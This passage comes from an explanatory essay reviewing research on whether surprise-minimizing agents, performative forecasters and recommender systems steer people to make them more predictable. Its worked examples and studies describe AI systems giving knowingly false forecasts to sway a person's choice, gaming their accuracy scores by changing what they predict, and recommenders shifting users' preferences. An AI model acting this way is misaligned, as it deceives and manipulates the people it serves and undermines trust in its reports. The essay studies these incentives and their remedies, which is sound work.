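| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
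| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Only information gain makes following the dog strictly best, and only niche creation, used alone, makes shutting it in strictly best. Under the other rewards, different behaviors tie for best. IC2 penalizes changes in belief, so a robot that has never seen the dog and has a vague but steady belief about it does as well as one that has shut it in. A robot that glimpses the dog and then loses it does worse, because its belief keeps changing.

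### What the agents did

Besides the two rooms, Rhinehart and colleagues used a large 3D room with a bouncing box and a Doom arena where monsters approach an agent that can only turn and shoot. They trained each type of agent from three random seeds for 5 million steps, then ran each trained agent 50 times, for a total of 150 runs per method in each world. They compared the agents with random play and with "oracle" agents that had privileged information.

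The SMiRL agent, which minimized surprise in its camera images, tended to hide. In the two-room world, it often went to the empty room and left the dots moving. The agent rewarded for information gain looked for the moving objects and kept them in view, but generally didn't interfere with them. In Doom, it turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth around the monster. The IC2 agent found the dots and stopped them. It also froze the box, and in Doom it turned steadily in one direction while shooting monsters.

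These results partly support the reply that curious agents leave people alone. An agent that only sought information left the empty room but didn't control the objects. When Rhinehart and colleagues combined information seeking with niche creation, a drive for stability, the agent stopped hiding and took control of the objects. Across the three worlds, IC2 and the combination of niche creation and information gain controlled the objects best, in some cases nearly as well as the oracles.

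The combined reward is the most relevant to active inference because, with the sign reversed, it has nearly the same form as expected free energy. The main difference is that the reward measures surprise relative to the agent's own history instead of fixed preferences. So an agent with this reward resembles an active inference agent that prefers whatever has been normal so far.

In the box room, this agent often pinned the box against a wall without using the freeze action. The box then bounced between the agent and the wall at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect the agent did this because a box that still moves a little keeps providing information. A home assistant with the same two motives might limit someone to a choice between two films.

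The same agent behaved differently in Doom, where it mostly watched the monsters, much like the agent rewarded for information gain alone. Rhinehart and colleagues speculate that the information term outweighed the other term in Doom. The dog example allows both outcomes, since the combined reward gives the same score for following the dog as for shutting it in. The relative size of the two terms can therefore determine whether an agent observes something or confines it, and a designer may not know in advance which term will be larger.

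The agent that used niche creation without any information term also took some control, but with less effort. In Doom, it shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned left and right over the area it had cleared so that it saw as few others as possible.

### From dots to people

The experiments clearly support one step in the argument about people. Agents that weren't told to control anything learned to halt moving objects because this made their world easier to predict. The experiments also show that hiding isn't the only result of minimizing surprise, so a designer can't rely on such an agent to be passive.

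But control was very easy in these worlds. Tagging a dot takes one action, always works and lasts for the rest of the episode. Changing how somebody spends their evenings might take weeks of nudging and could fail. The dots also had no way to signal to the agent where they were about to go, so the experiments couldn't test whether an agent would cooperate with something that could.

Dots don't object or retaliate either, whereas people might. Doom's monsters fight back, but most people would want an agent to shoot them, so we can't learn from the game whether an agent would spare something harmless.

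People could also be more exposed to control than the dots were, if an agent has a better model of what it can't see. An agent has a reason to control something out of sight only if its model includes that thing and the possibility that it is changing. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy to collect experience that the model predicted badly. A home assistant whose model covers only the living room has no reason to influence what its user does at work. An assistant with a better model might have one, because it would gain from making the user's working life more regular too.

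### Choosing whether to raise or lower surprise

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid both hiding and aimless novelty-seeking by letting an agent choose its direction. Before each episode, a simple learning algorithm decides whether the agent will get its reward for lowering surprise or for raising it. After the episode, the algorithm receives this feedback:

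feedback = |entropy of the episode − entropy under random play| ÷ entropy under random play

It comes to favor whichever direction moves the entropy further from that of an agent acting at random. A random agent isn't controlling anything, so a large difference from it in either direction is taken as a sign of control.

The experiments used a static maze and a field of randomly moving butterflies, which disappear when the agent catches them. An agent that always minimized surprise caught butterflies but stood still in the maze. One that always maximized surprise found the maze's exit but avoided the butterflies, since they keep the scene changing. An adaptive agent, which could do either, learned to raise surprise in the maze and to lower it on a large 32 × 32 butterfly field, where it caught more than half the butterflies.

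On a small 10 × 10 field, however, the agent settled on raising surprise and left the butterflies alone. Even a random agent catches most of them there, so catching the rest changes little. It did the same on the large field when the researchers crowded it with butterflies. Whether the agent left the butterflies alone thus depended on how its effect compared with that of random play.

The evenings example shows how this rule might treat people, if we assume that an assistant acting at random leaves their habits as they were. The assistant learns to make the largest percentage change in entropy it can, whatever the person wants. Someone who chooses evenly among four activities has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. The assistant can't raise it but can cut it by 88% with the film routine, so it learns to impose the routine. Someone who already watches a film on 97% of evenings has an entropy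 of 0.24 bits. Lowering that to zero is a 100% change, while raising it to 2 bits is a change of more than 700%, so the assistant learns to disrupt the routine.

### Curiosity that removes things

More recent work makes it harder to say that information-seeking agents leave things as they are. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, trained an agent called PRIME in the small versions of the same two worlds. They derived its reward from expected free energy but gave it no preferences. It gets more reward for learning how the world works, and less for actions whose results are noisy. They ran each method with 15 random seeds:

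| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND (novelty-seeking) | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

The information-seeking agent caught more butterflies than the surprise-minimizing one. PRIME estimates how much it has left to learn by counting how often it has tried each action in each situation, and its description of a situation includes the number of butterflies still alive. Every catch therefore puts it in a situation it has visited less often. Furutanpey and Dustdar report that this was the main source of novelty driving its behavior.

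Like PRIME, Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-maximizing agent sought novelty, but it avoided the butterflies in the same kind of world because it measured novelty differently. It compared each state only with earlier ones in the same episode, and a field full of butterflies keeps producing new arrangements. PRIME's counts carry over from one episode to the next, so a field with few butterflies left was new to it.

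A curious home assistant might similarly try to find out what its user does when no friends call. This is the problem of learning by provoking people, which here arose in a trained agent without anyone looking for it. The attraction should fade as the counts grow, so curiosity alone wouldn't make the assistant keep the friends away for good. But Furutanpey and Dustdar's theory predicts that once such an agent has learned what it can, only the penalty for noise remains, so the agent prefers whatever varies least. Their experiments mainly tested the learning phase, so they don't show how strong that later preference would be.

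SMiRL's result with the butterflies may be weak partly because its agents trained for only 250,000 steps in this study, compared with 10 million in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments.

### An agent that opens the fence

An agent can also have the opposite objective. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, designed agents that seek as much variety as possible. At each step the reward is:

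reward = α × entropy of the agent's next action + β × entropy of the state that follows

The agent adds up this reward over future steps, counting later ones less. The weights α and β set how much it values variety in its own actions and in what happens next, respectively.

In one simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent shared a small grid with a pet that moved at random. A lever opened and closed a fence that confined the pet but not the agent. When β was zero, the fence was open about half the time and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it had started. When β equaled α, the agent almost always left the fence open. To do this, it had to give up some variety in its own actions, because working the lever was one of them. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism.

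This is the clearest demonstration that an objective can protect another creature's freedom of movement. It works because the objective rewards variety in the state, which includes the pet's position. But it would reward that variety just as much if the pet hated being outside, and the agent might keep waking a pet that preferred to sleep. In another test, agents with a high β were drawn to a room where their actions had random effects, although agents that planned further ahead spent less time there. People might not want to live with an assistant that seeks randomness for its own sake.

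Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their agents with ones that minimize expected free energy, which behaved much less variably in a grid with four rooms and when balancing a pole on a cart. They prove that the best policy for an agent that minimizes expected free energy is deterministic, apart from ties. This version of expected free energy consists only of the divergence between predicted and desired states, in a world that the agent can fully observe, so it leaves out the epistemic value that defenders rely on. The comparison also concerns how varied the agent's own behavior is, and an agent that behaves very regularly could still leave everyone around it free.

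### Tests that involve people

In 2026, several groups applied these ideas to interactions with people. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, used expected free energy to choose which trivia questions to ask, in two experiments with 200 participants in total. The first experiment measured how much each participant knew about a subject. The system had no preferences about the answers, so it chose the question it expected to be most informative and stopped when no question was worth asking. It needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed test. In the second experiment, the system looked for questions that best separated people with and without a college education, and it identified the best question up to three times as accurately as a fixed design.

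This shows that expected free energy can work well with real people, at least for learning about them. We can learn little from it about simplification, because the results concern efficiency and accuracy, and the system could only ask trivia questions, which gave it hardly any means of changing someone's habits. It also stopped asking once it had learned enough, whereas a home assistant that had learned enough would still be in the home and could do other things.

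*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives a planner more influence over what happens. It applies expected free energy to a vehicle that may meet pedestrians hidden from its view, and the planner must resolve its uncertainty about them while avoiding collisions. A vehicle can learn whether someone is behind a parked van by slowing down and edging out to look. It can't easily stop people from crossing roads, so it has much less opportunity to make them more predictable than an assistant that spends every evening with the same person.

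The study that comes closest to measuring variety used a different kind of agent, one that minimizes variational free energy, not expected free energy. In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, Fukushima and Tani (2026) compared two ways of teaching a humanoid robot to pick up a cylinder from different positions and put it back in the center of a table. In one, a human tutor moved the robot's passive arms through the whole task. In the other, the robot moved according to its own predictions, and the tutor pushed its arms only to correct them.

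The researchers ran ten rounds of teaching with each of three sets of positions. In the later rounds, robots that had moved together with the tutor succeeded in up to 90% of tests by the looser of two standards, compared with 10% for robots that the tutor had simply moved. The tutor used less force as the rounds went on. The robot's rising success suggests that this was because it was learning the task, rather than because the tutor was giving in to it. Fukushima and Tani report the same general pattern with an AI tutor instead of a human.

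This fits the view that mutual predictability is useful. It also involved a loss of variety, though a fairly harmless one, since the variety was only in ways of moving a robot's arms. The movements all completed the task when the tutor was in sole control, but they differed a lot in shape and timing. They became much more alike when the robot took part, except where the cylinder's new position required a difference. The experiment had only one human tutor, who was also one of the experimenters.

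## When does rewarding accurate forecasts reward steering?

The agents in these experiments changed their worlds by catching, freezing or shooting things. A system that only makes forecasts can't do that, but it can still change the world through people who act on its forecasts. If a navigation app predicts that a back road will be the fastest way home from a concert, so many drivers may take it that it jams. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes a default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives both as examples of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it is about.

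The worry about surprise-minimizing agents can also apply to a system that only makes forecasts and is rewarded only for accuracy, depending on how the system uses its score. If it picks whichever forecast will score best once people have reacted, it often has an incentive to steer them. A system that keeps fitting its forecasts to past outcomes has no such incentive, although it may still steer people by accident.

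### A student who hears the forecast

A school's software tells a student their chance of finishing a course, and the forecast affects whether the student finishes. A student who is told the chance is p finishes with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, which is 10% for a forecast of 0 and 90% for a forecast of 1.

A fixed point is a forecast that is true once announced. The only fixed point here is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the software announces 0.9, the real chance becomes 0.82.

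The school scores the software on squared error, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the student finishes, 0 otherwise). If the real chance is q, the expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. Average surprise splits similarly into entropy and divergence.

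| Forecast | Real chance | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast gets the worst score. Announcing 0 or 1 is slightly false, but it makes the student much easier to predict, which improves the score 16 times as much as the error worsens it.

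A forecast is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other forecast would do better. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a lower expected error when each is scored on the data it produces itself. For this student, 0.5 is stable. The optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, which aren't stable. On the records of students who had heard 1, for example, a forecast of 0.9 would have done better.

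Software that retrains on each year's results approaches the stable forecast of 0.5. If it starts by announcing 0.9, then 82% of students finish, so it announces 0.82 the next year, then about 0.76, then 0.70. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each year. Each change would have lowered its error on the students it has just learned from, but its actual error rises from 0.154 in the first year towards 0.25 because the students become harder to predict. Software that optimized its score would instead move its forecast away from 0.5.

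Scoring the software on surprise gives much the same result. A forecast of 1 would bring infinite surprise if even one student dropped out, so the best forecasts are about 0.04 and 0.96. After hearing 0.96, the student finishes with probability 0.87, and the average surprise is 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit for an honest forecast.

The high forecast leads most students to finish the course, and the low one leads most of them to drop out. The two forecasts do equally well on either score, so software optimized only for accuracy would not favor one over the other.

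### How much influence it takes

This student is very suggestible. If the chance of finishing were instead 0.3 + 0.4p, the fixed point would still be 0.5, but announcing it would give the lowest expected squared error, so even an optimizer would be honest. The optimizer is honest here only because the fixed point is exactly 0.5. A student who finishes with probability 0.64 + 0.2p is even less suggestible and has a fixed point of 0.8, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.9, which makes the real chance 0.82.

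*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such exaggeration is typical. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score only for reporting what it believes, if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error and surprise are both strictly proper. When forecasts do affect outcomes, every such rule rewards an inaccurate report in some situations, even where exactly one honest forecast exists. If people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and aren't specially arranged, a forecast that gives every outcome some chance is almost never both honest and best-scoring.

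Oesterheld and colleagues also calculate how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. Under squared error with two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the real chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the less suggestible student, the gap equals this limit, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth. By the same measure, two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart.

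For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make the gap as small as desired. These rules would be hard to use because they must penalize the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

A forecaster's influence also depends on its position in the market. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market in which the public forecast is an average of traders' reports, weighted by their capital. A trader with very little capital can hardly move the outcome, so it reports almost honestly, but a trader with a lot may not. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "performative power" for a firm's impact on people's behavior, which can let the firm steer them towards whatever is most profitable. One assistant that advises most of a town has more of this power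 than a hundred assistants that disagree with each other.

### Calibrated forecasts can be useless or harmful

A forecaster can be honest without a special scoring rule. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that one can always learn to make calibrated forecasts, however the forecasts influence people. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

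This settles an old dispute. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that suitable forecasts exist, but did not show how to find them. Perdomo's method starts with an algorithm that would stay calibrated even against an opponent who chose the outcomes. For each new case, the forecaster randomly picks one of the forecasting rules the algorithm used as it ran. The method works even if people react abruptly, for example when a school gives extra help to everyone below a cutoff.

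The random choice is necessary because some situations have no fixed point. In Perdomo's example, the real chance is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single forecast is true. A forecaster that picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.25 and its forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, suitably calibrated forecasts are performatively stable, so methods that aim at calibration lead to stability and may end up far from the optimum.

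Perdomo considers this a defect and thinks a good predictor should steer. Schools forecast who will drop out because they want to prevent it. Someone worried about simplification can accept that and still object to steering people just to make forecasts more accurate. As Perdomo points out, a designer can instead score the software on how many students finish. The software would then announce 1 and never 0, and the school could openly defend that goal, though not the exaggerated forecasts.

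A hospital example shows how little accuracy has to do with benefit. In Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, the hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without the care and 20% of the time with it. Three kinds of software would treat them as follows:

- Software that retrains never settles. It predicts 90%, the patients get the care and 20% die. It then predicts 20%, they get no care and 90% die.
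- Software that optimizes its score predicts exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the care, and 90% die.
- Software that mixes forecasts at random, as Perdomo suggests, could predict just over 70% for two patients in seven and just under 70% for the rest. On average 70% would die, as predicted.

The patients would do best with a prediction of 90% every time, which would be badly wrong because only 20% of them would die.

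A forecast can also cause the harm it predicts. Mayli M. (2021), in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, imagines a coma patient, Chris, whose tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and Chris dies. The prediction comes true whether or not he would have recovered had they continued it.

Checking a system's accuracy on the people it already serves may also mislead its developers. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyze a worst case in which the people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population does the opposite. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world by forecasting and learning from it. Similarly, a home assistant that had shaped its users' habits would have poor evidence about other people's habits.

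### Choosing between honest forecasts

Some situations have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If readers react as the paper assumes, the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster choosing among these to minimize its error would avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though a run is much more likely at 90%.

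If the AI doesn't have to be honest, the same formula for the readers' reactions gives a worse result. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected error is 0.054. The best reassuring forecast is about a 3% chance of a run, with an expected error of 0.078. An optimizer would therefore make a bank run likely to reduce its expected error slightly.

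### Steering a person's decision

People could try to avoid these problems by asking the forecaster what would happen under each option. If a forecast affects the outcome only by changing which option they choose, the forecast for each option can be true whichever they choose. But the forecaster may then gain by influencing that choice.

Suppose someone asks the home assistant whether they would have a better evening with friends or with a film. The assistant correctly estimates the chance of a good evening at 50% with friends and 25% with the film. If it reports these estimates, the person sees their friends, and the assistant's average surprise is 1 bit. If it instead says 20% for friends and 25% for the film, the person stays in, and its average surprise is only 0.81 bits. The false forecast about the friends doesn't add to its surprise, because nobody finds out how that evening would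 have gone.

These probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that Hudson repeats. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such steering when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best. The example resembles the original worry about people because the assistant steers the person to the more predictable evening without having any preference about films. Hudson warns that such incentives could make the world more predictable, and takes the extreme case from earlier work: "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

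Hudson also trained forecasters in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training took into account how each forecast would affect a simulated user's choice. The forecasters became more accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then declined. The user's benefit stopped rising at about the point where the decline began. Hudson built the incentive to influence the user's choice into the training, so the experiment shows the incentive's effects but doesn't measure how often it would arise.

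### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether steering would arise by itself. Abram Demski had written a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that forecasts anything and learns from its errors. An intern worries that several forecasts could each make themselves true, and that the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician answers that the machine only adjusts its outputs to better match what has happened, so it doesn't search for self-fulfilling forecasts and might never settle on one. An economist compares its workings to a market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expected, which would make the world less predictable. Demski didn't mean any of the characters to be entirely right.

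John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor need not model its own influence. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world may contain a box that makes forecasts, but nothing marks that box as the predictor itself. The predictor also can't take its own forecast into account before it has finished making it. Simulating itself to get the forecast early would require simulating itself simulating itself, and so on.

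One commenter doubted that this would last, because training tends to favor simple models, and a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent the thing that makes them. Another said it depends on the training. A system that learns from fixed records gains nothing by modeling its influence. But if it forecasts the real future, and training keeps whatever proves accurate, training will favor versions that find self-fulfilling forecasts. John_Maxwell accepted that this could happen with reinforcement learning, but had meant ordinary training on records.

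That distinction seems right, but a predictor can make things more regular without modeling itself. A further comment on the post describes a machine that predicts either A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine treats its predictions as having no effect, and predicts each outcome as often as it estimates that outcome occurs. If it starts by predicting A half the time, A happens 49.5% of the time, so it learns to predict A slightly less often. Its share of A predictions keeps falling until it predicts only B. By then the entropy of the outcomes has fallen from about 1 bit to zero, although the machine had no goal of lowering it.

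Reactions pull a retrained forecaster to the middle in the student example but to an extreme in this model, and people's reactions to a home assistant could do either. In another example from the discussion, a person often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. The machine learns which predictions work best as suggestions, and the person's behavior becomes steadily more regular. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell's follow-up, adds that belief in very accurate predictors could itself produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

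### Blocking the route through the world

Demski's essay *Partial Agency* distinguishes two ways a system can lower its prediction error: a "legitimate" way, predicting a given case better, and an "illegitimate" way, influencing other cases through its answer. Developers can leave that influence out when calculating how to adjust the system by using a stop-gradient, which treats part of a formula as constant.

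In the example of the suggestible student, suppose the software currently announces 0.6, which makes the real chance 0.58. With a stop-gradient, the software treats 0.58 as fixed and lowers its forecast towards it. Without one, it takes into account that a higher forecast would make the student more predictable, so it raises its forecast.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that a forecaster with a stop-gradient can converge only to a fixed point. Its forecasts still change what people do and may be self-fulfilling, but it no longer chooses between outcomes by how predictable they are. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than optimizing the score, because the forecasts are honest and no hidden aim determines which one comes true.

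The starting point and the details of training determine which fixed point the AI reaches. In the bank example, an AI that retrains from a forecast of 59% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%. A forecast of 60% is also honest, but the slightest error leads away from it. Blocking therefore gives good results only if every fixed point the AI is likely to reach is acceptable. Treutlein and Hudson say the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

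Developers can also remove the block unintentionally. Ordinary training moves each forecast towards what happened, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient. But if the score is accuracy, policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning that tries different outputs and reinforces the ones that score well, lead to the performative optimum. Learning how well each possible forecast scores and choosing the best has the same result. Even if the training itself is ordinary, searching over training settings and keeping those that produce the lowest total error can bring the incentive back. Researchers have built tests to expose such hidden incentives. Hudson adds that a forecaster might learn by itself to search for high-scoring forecasts, or that competition between firms might favor systems that steer.

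### Scores that don't reward regularity

Designers could change the score instead. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If it predicts many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If it predicts few, the government does nothing and there are many. A pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be right even though no single forecast is. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward false forecasts in such cases, as with the evening among friends.

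One of their remedies is to score only the gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about, not how unpredictable the outcome is. For the student, that means scoring (p − q)² and dropping q(1 − q). The school can't observe q, but it can estimate (p − q)² by announcing the same forecast to two similar students who don't influence each other and multiplying the two errors. If the software announces 1, the product is 1 when both drop out and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.01. If the software announces 0.5, the product is equally likely to be 0.25 or −0.25, so it averages zero and the honest forecast now scores best.

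This scoring method would penalize a surprise-minimizing agent only for errors that a better model could remove, so the agent would have no reason to impose the film routine. But the method needs repeated outcomes under the same conditions, and each of a person's evenings happens only once. The method also leaves the newspaper's AI indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run, since both forecasts are honest.

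Hudson's remedy is to make two or more forecasters compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one of them gets the person to stay in with a film, the evening becomes easier for all of them to predict, so none gains an advantage. If one falsely says 20% for the evening with friends, another can give the honest figure of 50%. The person then goes out, and the honest forecaster scores higher. Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the person ends up with the option they would most prefer. In the toy world, competition kept forecasters from learning to steer and reduced steering in those that had already learned it. Real forecasters would know different things and might find ways to collude, so the proof doesn't establish how well this would work with people.

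### Where an active inference agent belongs

An active inference agent fits its data when it perceives and learns, much as the software does when it is retrained. But it also chooses its plans by their predicted effects, including effects on people, so it is an optimizer. SMiRL agents are also optimizers, because they learn by reinforcement.

Such an agent is also less constrained than a forecaster that optimizes its score. The forecaster loses points when its announcement is false. For the agent, an announcement is an action like any other, and what it says can differ from what it believes. Suppose it knows how the suggestible student reacts, and treats whatever remains uncertain as noise. These are its scores in bits for three announcements, where lower is better:

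| What the agent minimizes | Announce 0 | Announce 0.5 | Announce 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise under its own model | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| G, with no preference about finishing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G, with a preferred probability of 0.9 for finishing | 3.00 | 1.74 | 0.47 |

An agent that minimizes only surprise announces 0 or 1 and privately expects 0.1 or 0.9. Its private forecast is accurate, so it isn't penalized for the lie. Oesterheld and colleagues' limits on exaggeration don't apply to it, because they depend on scoring the announcement. With the less suggestible student, an optimizing forecaster would announce 0.9, but this agent would announce 1.

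If the agent minimizes expected free energy, the result depends on its preferences and its model, as it did with the four activities. An agent with no preference about finishing has no reason to steer the student, unless the outcome would reveal the student's motivation. It would then favor 0.5, which leaves the most to learn. An agent that prefers students to finish steers them towards finishing, and forecasts 1 although it believes the probability is 0.9.

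A stop-gradient is harder to apply to such an agent. A forecaster can do its job while ignoring its effects on people, but an agent that ignored all its effects on the student couldn't choose to help them. Its designers would have to specify which effects it may consider when choosing what to do, for example by letting it plan how to explain a difficult chapter but not how to change the student's expectations.

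## Do learning systems change people to make them easier to predict?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already make people more predictable. These algorithms choose what to show people so as to get as many clicks as possible. Russell claims that changing people's preferences until they are more predictable works better than only learning what each person likes, because the algorithm can then show them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so making people more extreme would get the algorithms more clicks.

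Suppose a news feed shows its reader one article a day, and the reader clicks only if it is on the topic they want that day. If they are equally likely to want any of four topics, the feed gets a click on 25% of days. If they want politics on 97% of days, the feed can get a click that often by always showing politics.

Russell claims that the algorithms have an incentive to make people predictable, that training leads them to act on it, and that people have changed as a result. These claims need different evidence, because an incentive may be too weak for training to produce the behavior, and people could become more predictable even if no algorithm was optimized for that.

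### Tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads a system to raise its score by changing what it has to predict instead of predicting it better. They call an incentive "present" if some behavior would raise the score, "revealed" if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and changing the training method can reveal it.

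Researchers built two "unit tests", tiny tasks in which a system can raise its score either as intended or by changing what it will face later. In one, the system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error at any single step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second raises the error on the first to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

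Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce that prediction's error, passed this test. Systems trained by population-based training often failed. This method trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. A system that predicts more than 0.5 makes its own task easier, so it scores well and gets copied. Failures were more common when the population was larger or replacements were more frequent.

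The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a point on the next move. Krueger and colleagues set the systems to count only the immediate reward, so they should always have defected. But population-based training again often led them to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without a population. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its data came from cooperation after cooperation, which scores 0, and defection after defection, which scores −0.5. As a result, it estimated about the same reward for cooperating as for defecting. Designers therefore can't assume that making a system short-sighted will stop it from steering people.

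To fix this, the researchers rotated the systems among separate copies of each task, so that when one system changed a task, a different system benefited. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training.

They then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article on some topic increased their interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 trials, using 20 recommenders at a time for population-based training. This method improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong systems can exploit the incentive. Rotating the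 recommenders didn't help here.

The simulated users' interests changed under both training methods because the researchers built the simulation that way. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase the change, but it doesn't show how easily real people's interests shift. It is still unusually relevant to surprise-minimizing agents because the recommenders were scored on accuracy rather than clicks.

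*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) similarly reports that a standard Q-learning algorithm in a simulated media recommender learned to shift users' preferences through its recommendations.

### Measuring and penalizing preference shifts

Designers could try to measure how a system would shift users' preferences before they release it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes this, and its example of manipulation is changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

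Each user's preference was a direction on a circle and started near 130°. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those directions. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. They also trained a version of the long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences.

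| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The last two columns score users' chosen items against their original preferences and their "natural" preferences, instead of the preferences they ended up with. Natural preferences are those the users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that had almost no value by users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far. With the penalty, the long-term recommender got about 30% less engagement, but the items its users chose scored much higher in both columns.

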